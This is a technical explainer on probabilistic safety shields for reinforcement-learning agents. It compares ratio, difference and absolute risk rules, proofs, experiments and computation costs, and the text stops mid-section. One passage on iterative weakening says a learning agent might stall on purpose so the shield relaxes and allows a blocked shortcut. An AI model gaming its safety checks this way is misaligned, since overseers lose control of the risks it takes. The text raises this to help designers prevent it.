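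Their proof concerns the risk without a horizon. With a horizon, small discrepancies can appear because the safest action may depend on how many rounds are left. With seven rounds left, the safest action for the robot at junction J is to wait, at a risk of 0.0986. A shield with h = 8 and δ = 1 makes it cross, at a risk of 0.10. A calculation that began one round earlier, before the robot reached J, would have used 0.0986.

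### When the safest action has no risk

If r* is 0, the rule becomes δ · r(a) ≤ 0. For any δ above 0, however small, the shield then blocks every action that carries any risk, even one in a billion. It behaves like the classical shield in such a state, even though the agent could reasonably take a small risk there.

In all four models that Heck and colleagues tested, including a slippery corridor and two drone deliveries, some policy could avoid accidents completely from the start. The ratio rule therefore allowed no risky choice for any δ, so it offered no benefit over the classical shield.

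The zero may also be wrong because the data are incomplete, as when the forklift never turned into J during recording. A tiny positive estimate causes nearly the same problem. If the model gives the turn into J a probability of 0.001 and subtracts the same amount from the probability of staying, waiting has a risk of about 0.0027 at h = 3, and crossing passes only if δ is at most 0.027. Smoothing removes exact zeros, but a ratio rule's decisions still depend heavily on how small the remaining estimate is.

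The ratio rule is therefore most sensitive to the probabilities of very rare moves, which are the numbers engineers know least about. A simple fix would be to choose a small floor f and allow an action if δ · r(a) is at most the larger of r* and f. With f = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, any action with a risk of up to 0.02 would pass, however safe the alternatives were. The safest action would still always pass. This rule would add a second parameter, and the engineers would have to defend the floor as an acceptable risk for a single decision.

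### Fixed differences and absolute bounds

A shield can use a fixed difference instead of a ratio. It allows an action if r(a) ≤ r* + κ, where κ is the extra risk that the designer accepts for one decision. This rule still works when the smallest risk, r*, is zero. With κ = 0.01, the shield then allows actions with a risk of up to 0.01.

The difference rule's weakness is that the right κ depends on how large the risks in the model typically are. Where the safest action has a risk of 0.001, a κ of 0.04 allows actions up to 41 times as risky. Heck and colleagues tested this rule and found that on many of their models it behaved either like no shield or like the classical shield. In a power management model, where the aim is to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out, the rule let a reward-driven agent do practically anything. The agent's probability of failure stayed at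 0.479, the same as without a shield, probably because each action added less than κ to the risk and was allowed, and the risk built up over many decisions. In the corridor, with safety bounds of 0.05 and 0.1, the rule allowed only 2% of the reward-driven agent's choices, as the classical shield did.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a relative rule similar to the δ-shield, but based on the probability of avoiding an accident. It allows an action if this probability is at least λ times that of the best available action. In the paper's example, λ is 0.6 and the best action avoids an accident with probability 0.75, so the rule allows actions with a probability of at least 0.6 · 0.75 = 0.45. The best action therefore has a risk of 0.25, and the rule allows risks up to 0.55. A δ-shield with δ = 0.6 would allow risks only up to 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42.

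The gap is much wider when accidents are rare. At the junction with h = 3, the two actions stay safe with probabilities 0.90 and 0.947, so crossing passes for any λ up to 0.95, whereas in the δ-shield it passes only for δ up to 0.531. Rearranging the safety ratio shows why. The rule is the same as

r(a) − r* ≤ (1 − λ)(1 − r*),

and if r* is small, this is practically a fixed difference of 1 − λ. Two shields that both advertise a "relative threshold of 0.9" can therefore be very different in strictness.

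The most direct rule is an absolute bound, where the shield allows an action if r(a) ≤ λ, whatever the alternatives are. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson et al., 2019) applies this rule to a car turning left at a junction without traffic lights, where another car and a pedestrian may be in the way. The specification, "no collision until the goal", must hold with probability above 0.9999. An action is acceptable if at least one way of continuing after it meets this requirement.

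Bouton and colleagues set no horizon. They repeat the backward calculation until the values stop changing, which works here because each run ends at the goal or in a collision. Their formula also requires the car to reach the goal eventually, so standing still forever doesn't count as success. This avoids the problem that a short horizon makes delaying a crossing look safer than it is. Jansen and colleagues suggest a similar option of including the agent's goal in the specification when that goal is known.

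The controlled car chooses among hard braking, moderate braking, constant speed and acceleration. Bouton and colleagues made the calculation finite by dividing positions into 2-metre steps and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 metres per second. This gave 204 states for the controlled car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. Combining all three would have given about 23 million states, so they solved the problem with the other car and the problem with the pedestrian separately, and allowed only actions that were acceptable in both.

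In 10,000 simulated runs with both road users present, an ordinary RL agent collided in 0.96% of runs and a hand-written rule-based driver in 3.62%. The RL agent restricted to acceptable actions had no collisions and took 28 time steps on average, compared with 22 for the unrestricted agent and 42 for the rule-based driver. An agent that picked at random among the acceptable actions also had no collisions, but took 87 steps. The random agent's result is better evidence of the shield's effect because that agent does nothing itself to avoid collisions.

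The runs can't confirm the figure of 0.9999, as Bouton and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that averages one collision per 10,000 runs would complete 10,000 runs without a collision about 37% of the time. The simulated road users also followed the rules that the model assumed, so the experiment tested the calculation but not the quality of a model learned from observation.

When risks are small, the ratio, difference and absolute rules differ more than one would expect from their formulas. The table compares them at the junction and in two other invented states, with δ = 0.5, κ = 0.04 and λ = 0.12.

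| Risks of the two actions | Ratio, δ = 0.5 | Difference, κ = 0.04 | Absolute bound, λ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.053 and 0.10 (junction, h = 3) | both allowed | only the safer | both allowed |
| 0 and 0.001 (open hall) | only the safer | both allowed | both allowed |
| 0.30 and 0.33 (tight corner) | both allowed | both allowed | neither allowed |

The ratio rule is strictest in the open hall, where accidents are unlikely. The absolute bound has the clearest meaning, because a designer can state and defend "at most a 12% chance of an accident in the next h rounds" without knowing what other actions will be available. But in the tight corner, the absolute bound blocks every action the robot could take.

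### States with no allowed action

Computer scientists call a state with no available actions a deadlock. If a warehouse robot reaches a deadlock, a nearby forklift can keep moving while the robot does something nobody chose, such as repeating its last command or stopping where it is. Stopping is itself an action, and it may be dangerous according to the model.

The relative rules can't cause a deadlock, because the safest action passes in every state. Since δ is at most 1, δ · r* ≤ r*, and since κ is not negative, r* ≤ r* + κ. Jansen and colleagues state in a lemma that the shielded MDP is free of deadlocks if and only if the original MDP is.

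An absolute bound alone can block every action. At the junction with h = 3, a λ of 0.05 blocks both crossing, which has a risk of 0.10, and waiting, which has a risk of 0.0531. Jansen and colleagues discuss a stricter version that judges each action by the probability of an accident if the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards. Under this version, with an unlimited horizon, waiting has a risk of 0.167 and crossing still has a risk of 0.10, so a λ of 0.12 would allow only crossing and a λ of 0.05 would again block both.

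An absolute bound therefore needs a fallback for states where no action is acceptable. In those states, Bouton and colleagues switch to the safest policy. In their scenario with both a car and a pedestrian, the controlled car brakes hard if no action is acceptable for both. They consider hard braking always safe in that setting, but it would not be safe everywhere, for instance with a lorry close behind. The safest action in the model is therefore the better general choice.

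*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its theory that some action always meets the bound, and notes that otherwise no shield exists. In practice, when no action meets the bound, it selects the closest one and allows every action within a range κ of that one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also combines an absolute bound with a fixed difference.

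If κ is large, the combined rule can allow a riskier action when the outlook becomes slightly worse. Take λ = 0.05 and κ = 0.05 at the junction. With h = 2, waiting has a risk of 0.0376 and passes, and the shield blocks crossing. With h = 3, waiting has a risk of 0.0531, so neither action meets the bound and the fallback applies. The fallback allows every action with a risk of up to 0.0531 + 0.05, including crossing, which has twice the permitted risk. Setting κ to zero avoids this by allowing only the safest actions in such states, but it also restricts the agent when it may need more options to get out of a difficult position.

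An absolute bound with the safest action as fallback can also be written as a δ-shield whose δ varies by state. Jansen and colleagues allow for this, saying that δ may depend on the smallest risk in each state. If that risk, r*, is above zero, setting δ = min(1, r*/λ) gives the same shield as the absolute bound λ. When r* is below λ, the limit r*/δ equals λ, and when r* is above λ, δ is 1 and only the safest action passes. At the junction with h = 3 and λ = 0.12, this gives δ = 0.44. The formula fails if r* is 0, because δ would then be 0 and every action would pass.

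For a new system, the absolute bound with this fallback seems the best starting point. Its parameter has a meaning outside the model, it works even when some risks are exactly zero, and the agent always has an action available. None of the three rules limits the risk of a whole run, though, because each applies to one decision at a time and small permitted risks add up.

### Lowering δ when the agent makes no progress

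A strict shield can keep an agent safe but prevent it from doing its task. With h = 3 and δ = 0.9, the robot has to wait at J for as long as the forklift stays at Y, which could be all night if the driver has parked it there.

Jansen and colleagues propose iterative weakening, in which the shield lowers δ by a small amount ε if the agent stops making progress on its task. This may allow additional actions. δ returns to its former value as soon as the agent makes progress again. Changing δ requires only one new comparison per action, using the stored risks. With ε = 0.1, δ would have to drop four times, from 0.9 to 0.5, before the robot at the junction could cross.

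By lowering δ, the designer accepts more risk because the robot is late. Crossing is no safer than before, and the model still estimates its risk at 0.10. Whether lowering δ is sensible depends on why the robot is stuck. If the forklift is parked, the true risk is close to zero and the model overestimated it. But if loading takes a fixed number of rounds, a long wait means the forklift is about to leave, and a shield that lowers δ on a similar schedule could permit the crossing in the same round that the forklift moves to X.

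The method also fails where the smallest risk is zero. Lowering δ has no effect there until δ reaches 0, when the shield allows every action, including any that are almost certain to end in a collision. A lower limit on δ prevents this but leaves the robot stuck. An absolute bound on risk that rises in small steps up to a fixed maximum would avoid both problems, since each step admits only actions with slightly higher risks.

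Designers also have to define progress, and Jansen and colleagues say that the method requires knowledge of the task. If designers measure progress by the agent's own reward, an agent that learns while the shield is adjusting may find that standing still for a while makes the shield allow a shortcut it had blocked. Designers can reduce this incentive by penalizing delays in the reward, or by lowering δ only in states where they have checked by hand that the additional actions are acceptable.

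## What the shield guarantees over a whole run

The δ-shield limits the extra risk of a single decision, but most operators care more about the chance of a collision over a whole shift.

Jansen and colleagues proved that the δ-shield leaves the lowest achievable accident probability in every state unchanged. The theorem does not limit the accident probability of the worst policy the shield still allows, and a learning agent may follow that policy instead of the safest one. They also point out that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to an accident with high probability.

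At the junction, with no horizon and δ = 0.9, the shield allows both crossing, at a risk of 0.10, and waiting, at 0.108. If the forklift stays put, the robot faces the same choice in the next round, and the shield allows both actions again. A robot that always waits therefore has an accident probability of 0.167, the same as it would without a shield.

### How small risks add up

It is possible to work out how far the risk can grow. Let V(s) be the lowest achievable accident probability from decision state s, without a horizon. Let W_n(s) be the highest accident probability that an agent can cause by making n decisions under the shield and then playing as safely as possible. With no shielded decisions, W_0(s) = V(s). With n decisions,

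W_n(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W_{n−1}(s′),

where the maximum runs over the allowed actions a, and s′ is the next decision state or an accident. Suppose that W_{n−1}(s′) is at most V(s′)/δⁿ⁻¹ in every state. The sum is then at most r(a)/δⁿ⁻¹, because the action risk r(a) is the average of V(s′). The ratio rule allows a only if r(a) ≤ V(s)/δ, so

W_n(s) ≤ V(s)/δⁿ.

For a shield that allows a fixed difference κ, the same steps give

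W_n(s) ≤ V(s) + nκ.

The table compares these bounds with the actual risk of a robot that waits n times and then crosses.

| Waits before crossing (n) | Actual risk | Ratio bound, δ = 0.9 | Difference bound, κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.169 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.287 | 0.200 |
| 22 | 0.163 | above 1 | 0.320 |

After 22 decisions the ratio bound exceeds one, so it no longer limits the risk. Both bounds overestimate the risk at the junction, but some layouts reach them. For example, a narrowing aisle could have a side exit at every step, where leaving by the first exit has a risk of 0.01 and each further exit is twice as risky as the one before. A shield with δ = 0.5 lets the robot drive on at every exit, because driving on only doubles the lowest achievable risk. After six such decisions, that risk has risen from 0.01 to 0.64.

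Risk grows more slowly at the junction because the robot may never face another decision. Each wait adds 0.008 to the risk, and the robot then faces the same choice again with probability 0.88. A robot that always waits therefore has an accident probability of 0.10 + 0.008 · (1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + …) = 0.10 + 0.008/0.12 ≈ 0.167. Similarly, any policy's accident probability is V plus the sum, over all the decisions it might face, of the probability of facing each decision times the extra risk it takes there.

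If the number of decisions is limited, the bounds can help choose δ. To keep the accident probability below λ for n decisions, δ has to be at least (V/λ)^(1/n). For λ = 0.12 and ten decisions at the junction, this gives 0.982, and a shield that strict never lets the robot wait. But a robot that waits up to twice and then crosses has a risk of 0.115, and only a third wait raises it above the limit, to 0.121. A rule that depends only on the current state can't allow two waits and forbid the third, because the state is the same each time.

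Both bounds assume risks computed without a horizon. If the horizon instead moves forward each round, the bounds can fail even at δ = 1, as they do for the robot that looks three rounds ahead and waits forever.

If the model is small enough, a model checker provides a better check of a finished shield than either formula. It can compute the maximum accident probability in the shielded MDP over all the policies the shield allows. If that probability is above λ, the engineers can raise δ and repeat the calculation. This always succeeds when V is at most λ and the risks have no horizon, since at δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions. However, the resulting shield may be very restrictive, because a single value of δ has to work for every state.

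### Assuming the worst about later choices

The stricter rule of Jansen and colleagues evaluates each action by assuming the worst possible later choices. If the robot's first action passes this test, the bound is guaranteed to hold for the whole run, whatever the robot does next.

However, the rule blocks many actions. With λ = 0.12, it forbids even a single wait at the junction, because the calculation includes the risk the robot would face if it then waited forever, even though the shield would block most of those later waits.

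The rule can also cause a deadlock, even in a run that is well within its bound. Suppose an allowed action takes the robot, with probability 0.1, to a corner where every option has a risk of 0.5. The corner adds only 0.05 to the risk of the whole run, but 0.5 is far above λ, so the rule blocks every action there. The shield can safely let the robot choose freely in the corner, because the test at the first decision already accounted for the worst case. This solution is not available if no action passes at the first decision.

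### Why no shield can have both properties

The classical shield guarantees safety and never changes a safe policy. Heck and colleagues ask whether a shield can do the same for a safety bound above zero. They define a shield as a function that takes the history and the agent's current choice, and returns the choice the agent carries out. They call a shield safe if every policy respects the bound after the shield corrects it. They call it permissive, in the strong sense, if it never changes a policy that already respects the bound.

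They prove that no shield can always have both properties, using an example with two branches. In a warehouse version, a dispatcher sends the robot into the north or south aisle, each with probability 0.5. In either aisle the robot can drive slowly, which carries no risk, or race, which always ends in a collision. A policy of racing in only one of the aisles, north or south, leads to an accident with probability 0.5, so it is safe under a safety bound of 0.5. A policy of racing in both is certain to end in a crash.

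Suppose the robot is in the north aisle and about to race. Stopping it would interfere with the safe policy of racing only in the north, so a permissive shield must let it race. The same argument applies in the south aisle. The shield therefore also allows a robot that races in both aisles, and the combined system has an accident with probability 1.

Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every bound strictly between 0 and 1 by adding a random first step. For a bound of 0.1, for example, the first step could lead straight to an accident with probability 0.05, to the dispatcher with probability 0.10, and to safety otherwise. The whole run then meets the bound exactly when the probability of an accident after reaching the dispatcher is at most 0.5.

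A bound on probability covers everything the robot might do, but the shield observes only the current run. This isn't a problem when the bound is zero, because any risk on any path is then a violation and the shield can check each path alone. The proof also depends on the shield having no access to the agent's policy. If it could inspect the whole policy in advance, it could calculate the accident probability and intervene only when necessary. For an agent that is still learning, it would have to repeat that calculation after every update.

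### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

The shield can't observe the branches the agent didn't take, so its design must include an assumption about how the agent would behave on them. Heck and colleagues construct one shield assuming the agent would be as careful as possible on every such branch, and another assuming it would be as reckless as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of what they call incurred risk. At each decision it adds the extra risk of the agent's choice, multiplied by the probability of having reached that decision:

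Σ Pr(h_k) · (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)).

Here h_k is the history up to the k-th decision, s_k is the state at that point, and d_k is the agent's choice there, which may be a random mix of actions. Q_min is the risk of that choice if the agent plays safely afterwards. The shield lets the agent choose freely as long as the total stays within a budget of λ − V_min(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state. If a choice would push the total over the budget, the shield replaces it with the safest actions.

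The pessimistic shield instead adds up incurred safety, which measures how much safer the agent's choices have been than the most reckless ones available, using V_max and the corresponding Q_max. The agent may take a risky action only if its total incurred safety is at least V_max(s_0) − λ.

In the paper's numerical example, an agent passes through three stages. In each of the first two, it can choose an action with an accident probability of 0.1 or one without risk. In the third, a risk of 0.1 is unavoidable. Over the whole run, the minimum accident probability is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.271, and λ is 0.2. At the first stage, the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the risk. The toss has an incurred risk of 0.045, within the optimistic budget of 0.1, so the optimistic shield allows it. Its incurred safety is 0.0405, short of the required 0.071, so the pessimistic shield makes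 the agent take the safe action.

Suppose the agent in the example would also take the risky action at the second stage. Its incurred risk then rises to 0.0855 if it took the risk at the first stage and survived, and to 0.09 if it avoided that risk. Both totals are within the budget, so the optimistic shield never intervenes. But the accident probability of the whole policy is 0.2305, above 0.2. The shield misses this because, on each path, it leaves out the risk that the agent takes on the other path.

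Under the pessimistic shield, the forced safe action at the first stage gives an incurred safety of 0.081. This exceeds 0.071, so the shield allows any action at the second stage. Even if the agent then takes the risk, its accident probability is 0.19, which is within the bound. However, the shield has blocked a first-stage coin toss that would have been harmless if followed by a safe action.

At the junction, with λ = 0.12, the optimistic shield works correctly. The budget is 0.02, and three successive waits would bring the incurred risk to 0.008, 0.015 and 0.021, so the robot may wait twice and then has to cross. The robot still has a decision to make on only one path, so the shield leaves out no risk. The pessimistic shield blocks waiting from the start, because waiting is the riskiest choice and adds no safety. It would accept a random choice in which the robot waits with a probability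 of up to 0.3. Even if the robot then waited forever, its accident probability would be 0.7 · 0.10 + 0.3 · 0.167, which is 0.12. Applying either rule to a randomizing agent requires giving the shield the probability of each action as well as the action drawn.

Heck and colleagues prove that the pessimistic shield is always safe and the optimistic shield is always permissive. Each also has a weaker form of the property it lacks. The optimistic shield ensures that the choices made so far could belong to some safe policy, and the pessimistic shield intervenes only when those choices could belong to an unsafe one. The paper's conclusion lists the optimistic shield among those that guarantee safety, but Heck and colleagues prove only the weaker property for it and mark it as unsafe in their own results.

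The δ-shield doesn't always have even the weaker properties. For any δ and any bound strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct an MDP in which a single allowed action violates the bound and no later choice can correct it. With δ = 0.9 and a bound of 0.1, this happens if the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and another has a risk of 0.105. They also construct an MDP in which every policy respects the bound but the δ-shield still blocks an action, because the alternative has zero risk.

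### Saturated shields

Between these two extremes are safe shields that can't be made more permissive without becoming unsafe. Heck and colleagues call them saturated. In the warehouse with two aisles, one saturated shield lets the robot race only in the north aisle, and another only in the south. There are infinitely many others, because for any p between 0 and 1, a saturated shield can let the robot race with probability up to p in the north and up to 1 − p in the south. The accident probability is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

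A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every bound that some policy can meet, and it allows at least everything the pessimistic shield allows. The optimistic shield combines all the saturated shields and allows any choice that at least one of them allows. This combination isn't safe, even though each saturated shield is safe alone. A designer therefore has to pick one saturated shield, which means deciding where the robot should be free to take risks, since the bound alone doesn't determine this.

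Heck and colleagues use the agent's own behaviour to decide which choices the shield allows. Their algorithm starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of earlier runs. Each entry consists of a history and the choice the agent tried to make. The algorithm provisionally adds the entry to the list of allowed choices and computes the highest accident probability of any policy that the enlarged shield would allow, assuming the agent takes the safest actions wherever the list has no entry. It keeps the entry if this probability is at most λ and discards it otherwise. Unlike the stricter rule of Jansen and colleagues, this calculation counts only those later choices that the shield would permit.

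The order of the log affects which risks the algorithm allows. If racing in the north comes first, it uses up the whole allowance, and the algorithm rejects racing in the south. An unimportant risk near the top of the log can so prevent a useful one further down.

The same method works without a log. In the online version, the shield records what the agent proposes during an episode and updates the list between episodes. It blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. The shield is safe in every episode, and it approaches a saturated one as the data grow.

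Updating after every step would avoid that first refusal, but Heck and colleagues show that it is unsafe. If the dispatcher sends the robot north, the shield adds racing in the north to its list, which is acceptable as long as the robot stays slow in the south. If the dispatcher sends it south, the shield adds racing in the south instead. Each of the two shields is safe on its own, but under this scheme a robot that always tries to race can do so in both aisles and is certain to crash. The shield therefore has to fix its list before the dispatcher's random choice of aisle.

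### How the shields compare in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on the four models where the ratio rule had not improved on the classical shield. These models have between 15 and about 87,000 states. On each model, they tested an agent that optimises only for reward, one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acts at random, with three safety bounds each. They built the offline shields from a million steps of the agent's behaviour. The table gives the results for the reward-driven agent with a bound of 0.2. Each entry is the accident probability, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

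| Model | No shield | Classical | Optimistic | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0.125, about 100% | 0.125, 94% | 0.125, 97% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.165, about 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% |
| Drone, small map | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.242, about 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Drone, large map | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.586, 97% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

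In the corridor, the agent respects the bound even without a shield, yet the classical shield blocks 98% of its choices. The offline and online shields allow most of them. On the large drone map, they reduce the accident probability from 0.912 to the permitted 0.2 and still allow about three quarters of the choices. Their advantage over the classical shield shrinks as the bound gets stricter. On the same map, the offline shield allows 26% of choices at a bound of 0.05, and at 0.01 it allows 16%, the same as the classical shield. The pessimistic shield is almost identical to the classical one throughout.

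The optimistic shield made the random agent almost no safer. In the corridor, the agent had an accident with probability 0.733 without a shield and 0.73 with the optimistic shield at all three bounds, the lowest of which was 0.05. This is probably because the formula for incurred risk weights each decision by the probability of the history leading to it. An agent that spreads its choices over thousands of paths makes each path improbable, so the total incurred risk on any one path stays small.

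The figures for the optimistic and online shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while the others come from model checking. In the power management model, the optimistic shield allowed practically every choice, yet its accident probability in the table is far below the unshielded agent's. The simulations probably stopped before many of the failures could happen, so the simulated figures may be too low. This doesn't affect the online shield's guarantee, which is based on a proof.

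Shields that track the whole history have useful lists only once similar histories recur. For the random agent on the small drone map, such a shield allowed 72% of choices after a million steps of data, the same as the classical shield. A version that ignores history and lists choices by state allowed 81% at a bound of 0.2, with an accident probability of only 0.027. In the corridor, however, the shield with memory allowed more choices than the one without, 20% compared with 2% for the reward-driven agent at a bound of 0.1.

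In three cases, the difference rule was clearly more permissive than the new shields and still satisfied the bound, but the rule does not guarantee that it will.

### Carrying a risk allowance in the state

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead tracks how much risk the agent may still take. Each state of its enlarged MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is an ordinary state and q is the highest accident probability allowed from there on. The run begins with q = λ.

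At every decision, the agent chooses an action and declares a risk allowance for each possible next state. The shield accepts the decision if the average of these allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q, and if no state's allowance is below its minimum risk, since the agent could not stay within a lower one. In practice, the shield uses a figure slightly above the minimum risk, because the algorithm that computes it approaches the true value from above.

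These conditions guarantee the bound. An accident state has a minimum risk of 1, so its allowance must be 1. The average allowance never rises above its starting value of λ, so the probability of being in an accident state can't rise above λ. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state the theorem for policies that depend only on the current pair (s, q), but this averaging argument seems to hold without that restriction.

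At the junction with λ = 0.12, a robot that waits must set aside an allowance of 1 for the collision at J, which has probability 0.02, and nothing for the case in which the forklift moves to X and clears the way. That leaves (0.12 − 0.02)/0.88, or about 0.114, for the case in which the forklift stays put. A second wait reduces the allowance to 0.106. A third would reduce it to 0.098, below the minimum risk of 0.10, so the shield blocks it. The robot may still randomize and wait with a probability of up to about 0.8, and at that limit the accident probability of the whole run is exactly 0.12. Two rounds at the same junction now count as different states if their allowances differ, so the shield can allow the first wait and block the third.

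Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in six small environments, including a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and about 100,000 safety-relevant states, using bounds from 0.001 to 0.05. Agents trained inside the shield stayed within the bound throughout training and reached nearly the full reward in the four grid environments. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard methods that build the constraint into the learning algorithm, seemed to learn the constraint but failed to optimize the reward in any of the six. The tight bounds may have put these methods at a disadvantage. When the researchers relaxed the bound to 0.5, CPO reached roughly the best policy in two environments, though much more slowly than the shielded agent.

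### Why the allowance escapes the impossibility result

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if the minimum risks are exact, the best policy inside their shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy. They show that every safe policy has a counterpart in the enlarged MDP that makes the same choices and, at each step, declares the original policy's accident probability from each possible next state. These declarations always pass because a policy's current accident probability is the average of its accident probabilities one step later, and none of those can be below the minimum. So this shield enforces the bound and admits every safe policy, which appears to be the combination that Heck and colleagues prove impossible.

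The two aisles show why there is no contradiction. Before the dispatcher decides, the robot has an allowance of 0.5 to divide between north and south. A robot that plans to race only in the north declares 1 for the north and 0 for the south, which averages 0.5, and one that plans to race only in the south declares the reverse. A robot that plans to race in both would have to declare 1 and 1, which the shield rejects. The impossibility proof relies on the shield being unable to tell, in the north aisle, whether the robot would also have raced in the south, and the declarations supply that information.

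The guarantee therefore depends on committing risk to the branches in advance. If the robot could declare its allowance after entering an aisle, it would declare 1 wherever it was and crash with certainty, as it does when a shield updates its list in the middle of an episode. Assigning p to the north and 1 − p to the south permits exactly what the saturated shield with that p permits. Heck and colleagues fix one such division before the episode begins, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the agent choose the division during the episode, always before the next chance outcome is known.

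However, "admits every safe policy" has a narrower meaning here than in the impossibility result. Heck and colleagues ask whether a shield can avoid interfering with an existing agent, and an existing agent makes no declarations. To run such an agent inside the enlarged MDP, someone has to supply them, and the declarations that are certain to work are the policy's future accident probabilities. Computing these requires the complete policy, which an ordinary shield doesn't have. An agent trained inside the shield learns to make the declarations along with its other choices, but this makes the learning problem larger. If the agent divides its allowance badly, the bound still holds, but the shield may later block an action that a better division would have allowed.

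## Making the computation small enough

According to Könighofer and colleagues, the time needed to compute the risks is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The number of states is the main obstacle. A safety-relevant MDP with n places and m adversaries has n^(m+1) · (m + 1) states, so adding a second adversary multiplies the number of states by 1.5n, and each further adversary multiplies it by a slightly smaller factor that is always greater than n. The table gives the number of states for a warehouse with 200 places and the memory needed to store one eight-byte risk per state.

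| Forklifts | States | Memory for the risks alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 0.6 MB |
| 2 | 24 million | 192 MB |
| 3 | 6.4 billion | 51 GB |
| 4 | 1.6 trillion | 12.8 TB |

Jansen and colleagues used a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. A model with three forklifts would need more than that, even without the packages. They describe five ways to reduce the work. Computing the shield state by state and ignoring adversaries that are too far away don't change the computed risks. Stopping at a horizon, treating adversaries one at a time and shielding only some decisions can make the computed risks too low, so the shield may allow actions it should block. Könighofer and colleagues write that one must obtain upper bounds when exact values can't be computed.

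### Stopping at a horizon

A robot that can't avoid a small risk in every round will eventually have an accident. Suppose its lowest achievable risk is 1 in 10,000 per one-second round. Over an eight-hour shift of 28,800 rounds, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9999²⁸⁸⁰⁰, or about 94%, and it approaches 1 over further shifts. The δ-shield then allows almost every action. The junction is an exception, with an unbounded risk of only 0.10, because the danger ends once the robot has passed X.

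With a horizon of h rounds, the calculation ends after a fixed number of passes and can leave out every place that no agent can reach within h rounds. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure requires. But a mission can last thousands of rounds, and a horizon that long saves little computation. Könighofer and colleagues use 20 steps in their demonstration with a delivery drone, and Jansen and colleagues use ten.

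The calculation treats anything after the horizon as safe. Suppose the robot is at the mouth of a dead-end aisle that is 12 places long and too narrow for two vehicles to pass. A forklift is directly behind it and, with probability 0.5, will follow the robot in and drive to the far end. The robot can stay ahead for 12 rounds, but in round 13 the forklift reaches the last place, where the robot is stuck. The true risk of entering the aisle is 0.5, but the computed risk with h = 10 is zero because the collision happens after the horizon.

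The ratio rule makes this worse. Suppose the robot could also turn into a side bay at a risk of 0.01. Because the aisle appears to carry no risk, the shield would block the bay for any δ above 0 and force the robot into the aisle. The collision comes within the horizon only after three rounds, when the forklift is already in the aisle and every action has a risk of 1.

Raising h to 13 solves the problem for this aisle but not for one with 30 places. Adding the trap to the accident set T takes less computation. If T contains every state in which the robot is in a dead-end aisle with a forklift behind it, even h = 1 gives the correct risk of 0.5. But engineers have to recognize the traps in advance, which is easy with a floor plan but hard in Pac-Man, where the ghosts can create a trap anywhere by approaching from several sides.

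### One small model for each decision

Jansen and colleagues build a small MDP for each decision state instead of building the whole MDP. Each small MDP contains only what the agents can reach from that state within the horizon. On a large open floor, an agent that can stay or move in four directions can reach 2h² + 2h + 1 places in h rounds, or 221 for h = 10. A robot and one forklift therefore give at most 221² · 2 states, or about 98,000, however large the warehouse is. The model checker needs little memory because it can discard each small MDP once it has computed the risks. Several processor cores can also work on different decision states at once.

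The saving depends on a short horizon. With h = 20, each agent can reach 841 places, and the small MDP for a robot and one forklift grows to 1.4 million states. With two forklifts, the same increase in h enlarges the MDP from 32 million states to 1.8 billion.

Building the shield in pieces works only because the δ-shield never blocks the safest action. Blocking an action at one crossing therefore doesn't change the lowest risk at another, and the model checker can compute the entries in any order. With the saturated shields of Heck and colleagues, however, allowing a risk in one aisle reduces the risk that can be allowed in another, so their algorithm has to evaluate the shield as a whole.

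Jansen and colleagues report these computation times for their Pac-Man mazes, on a single core with h = 10. The last column is the time divided by the number of checks.

| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking runs | Time (s) | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 | 0.10 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 | 0.18 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 | 0.07 |

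The largest shield took about five and a half hours to compute, which would be under an hour and a half if the work were spread evenly over the computer's four cores. Jansen and colleagues say many of the small MDPs had roughly a million states, but most were probably smaller, since the average run took 0.07 seconds.

Building the shield in pieces would still take too long by itself. An MDP with 10¹² states and five agents has about 2 · 10¹¹ decision states, which would take more than 400 years at 0.07 seconds each. Jansen and colleagues need only 269,426 runs because they also consider each ghost separately. For a maze with about 180 places, four ghosts give 4 · 180² = 129,600 pairs of positions. With two possible moves in each, that makes about 260,000 runs, close to the reported number.

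### One adversary at a time

For each adversary, the model checker computes the action risks as if no other adversary existed. The shield then combines the results by the inclusion-exclusion principle. If an action has risk r₁ from one forklift and r₂ from another, the combined risk is

r₁ + r₂ − r₁ · r₂ = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

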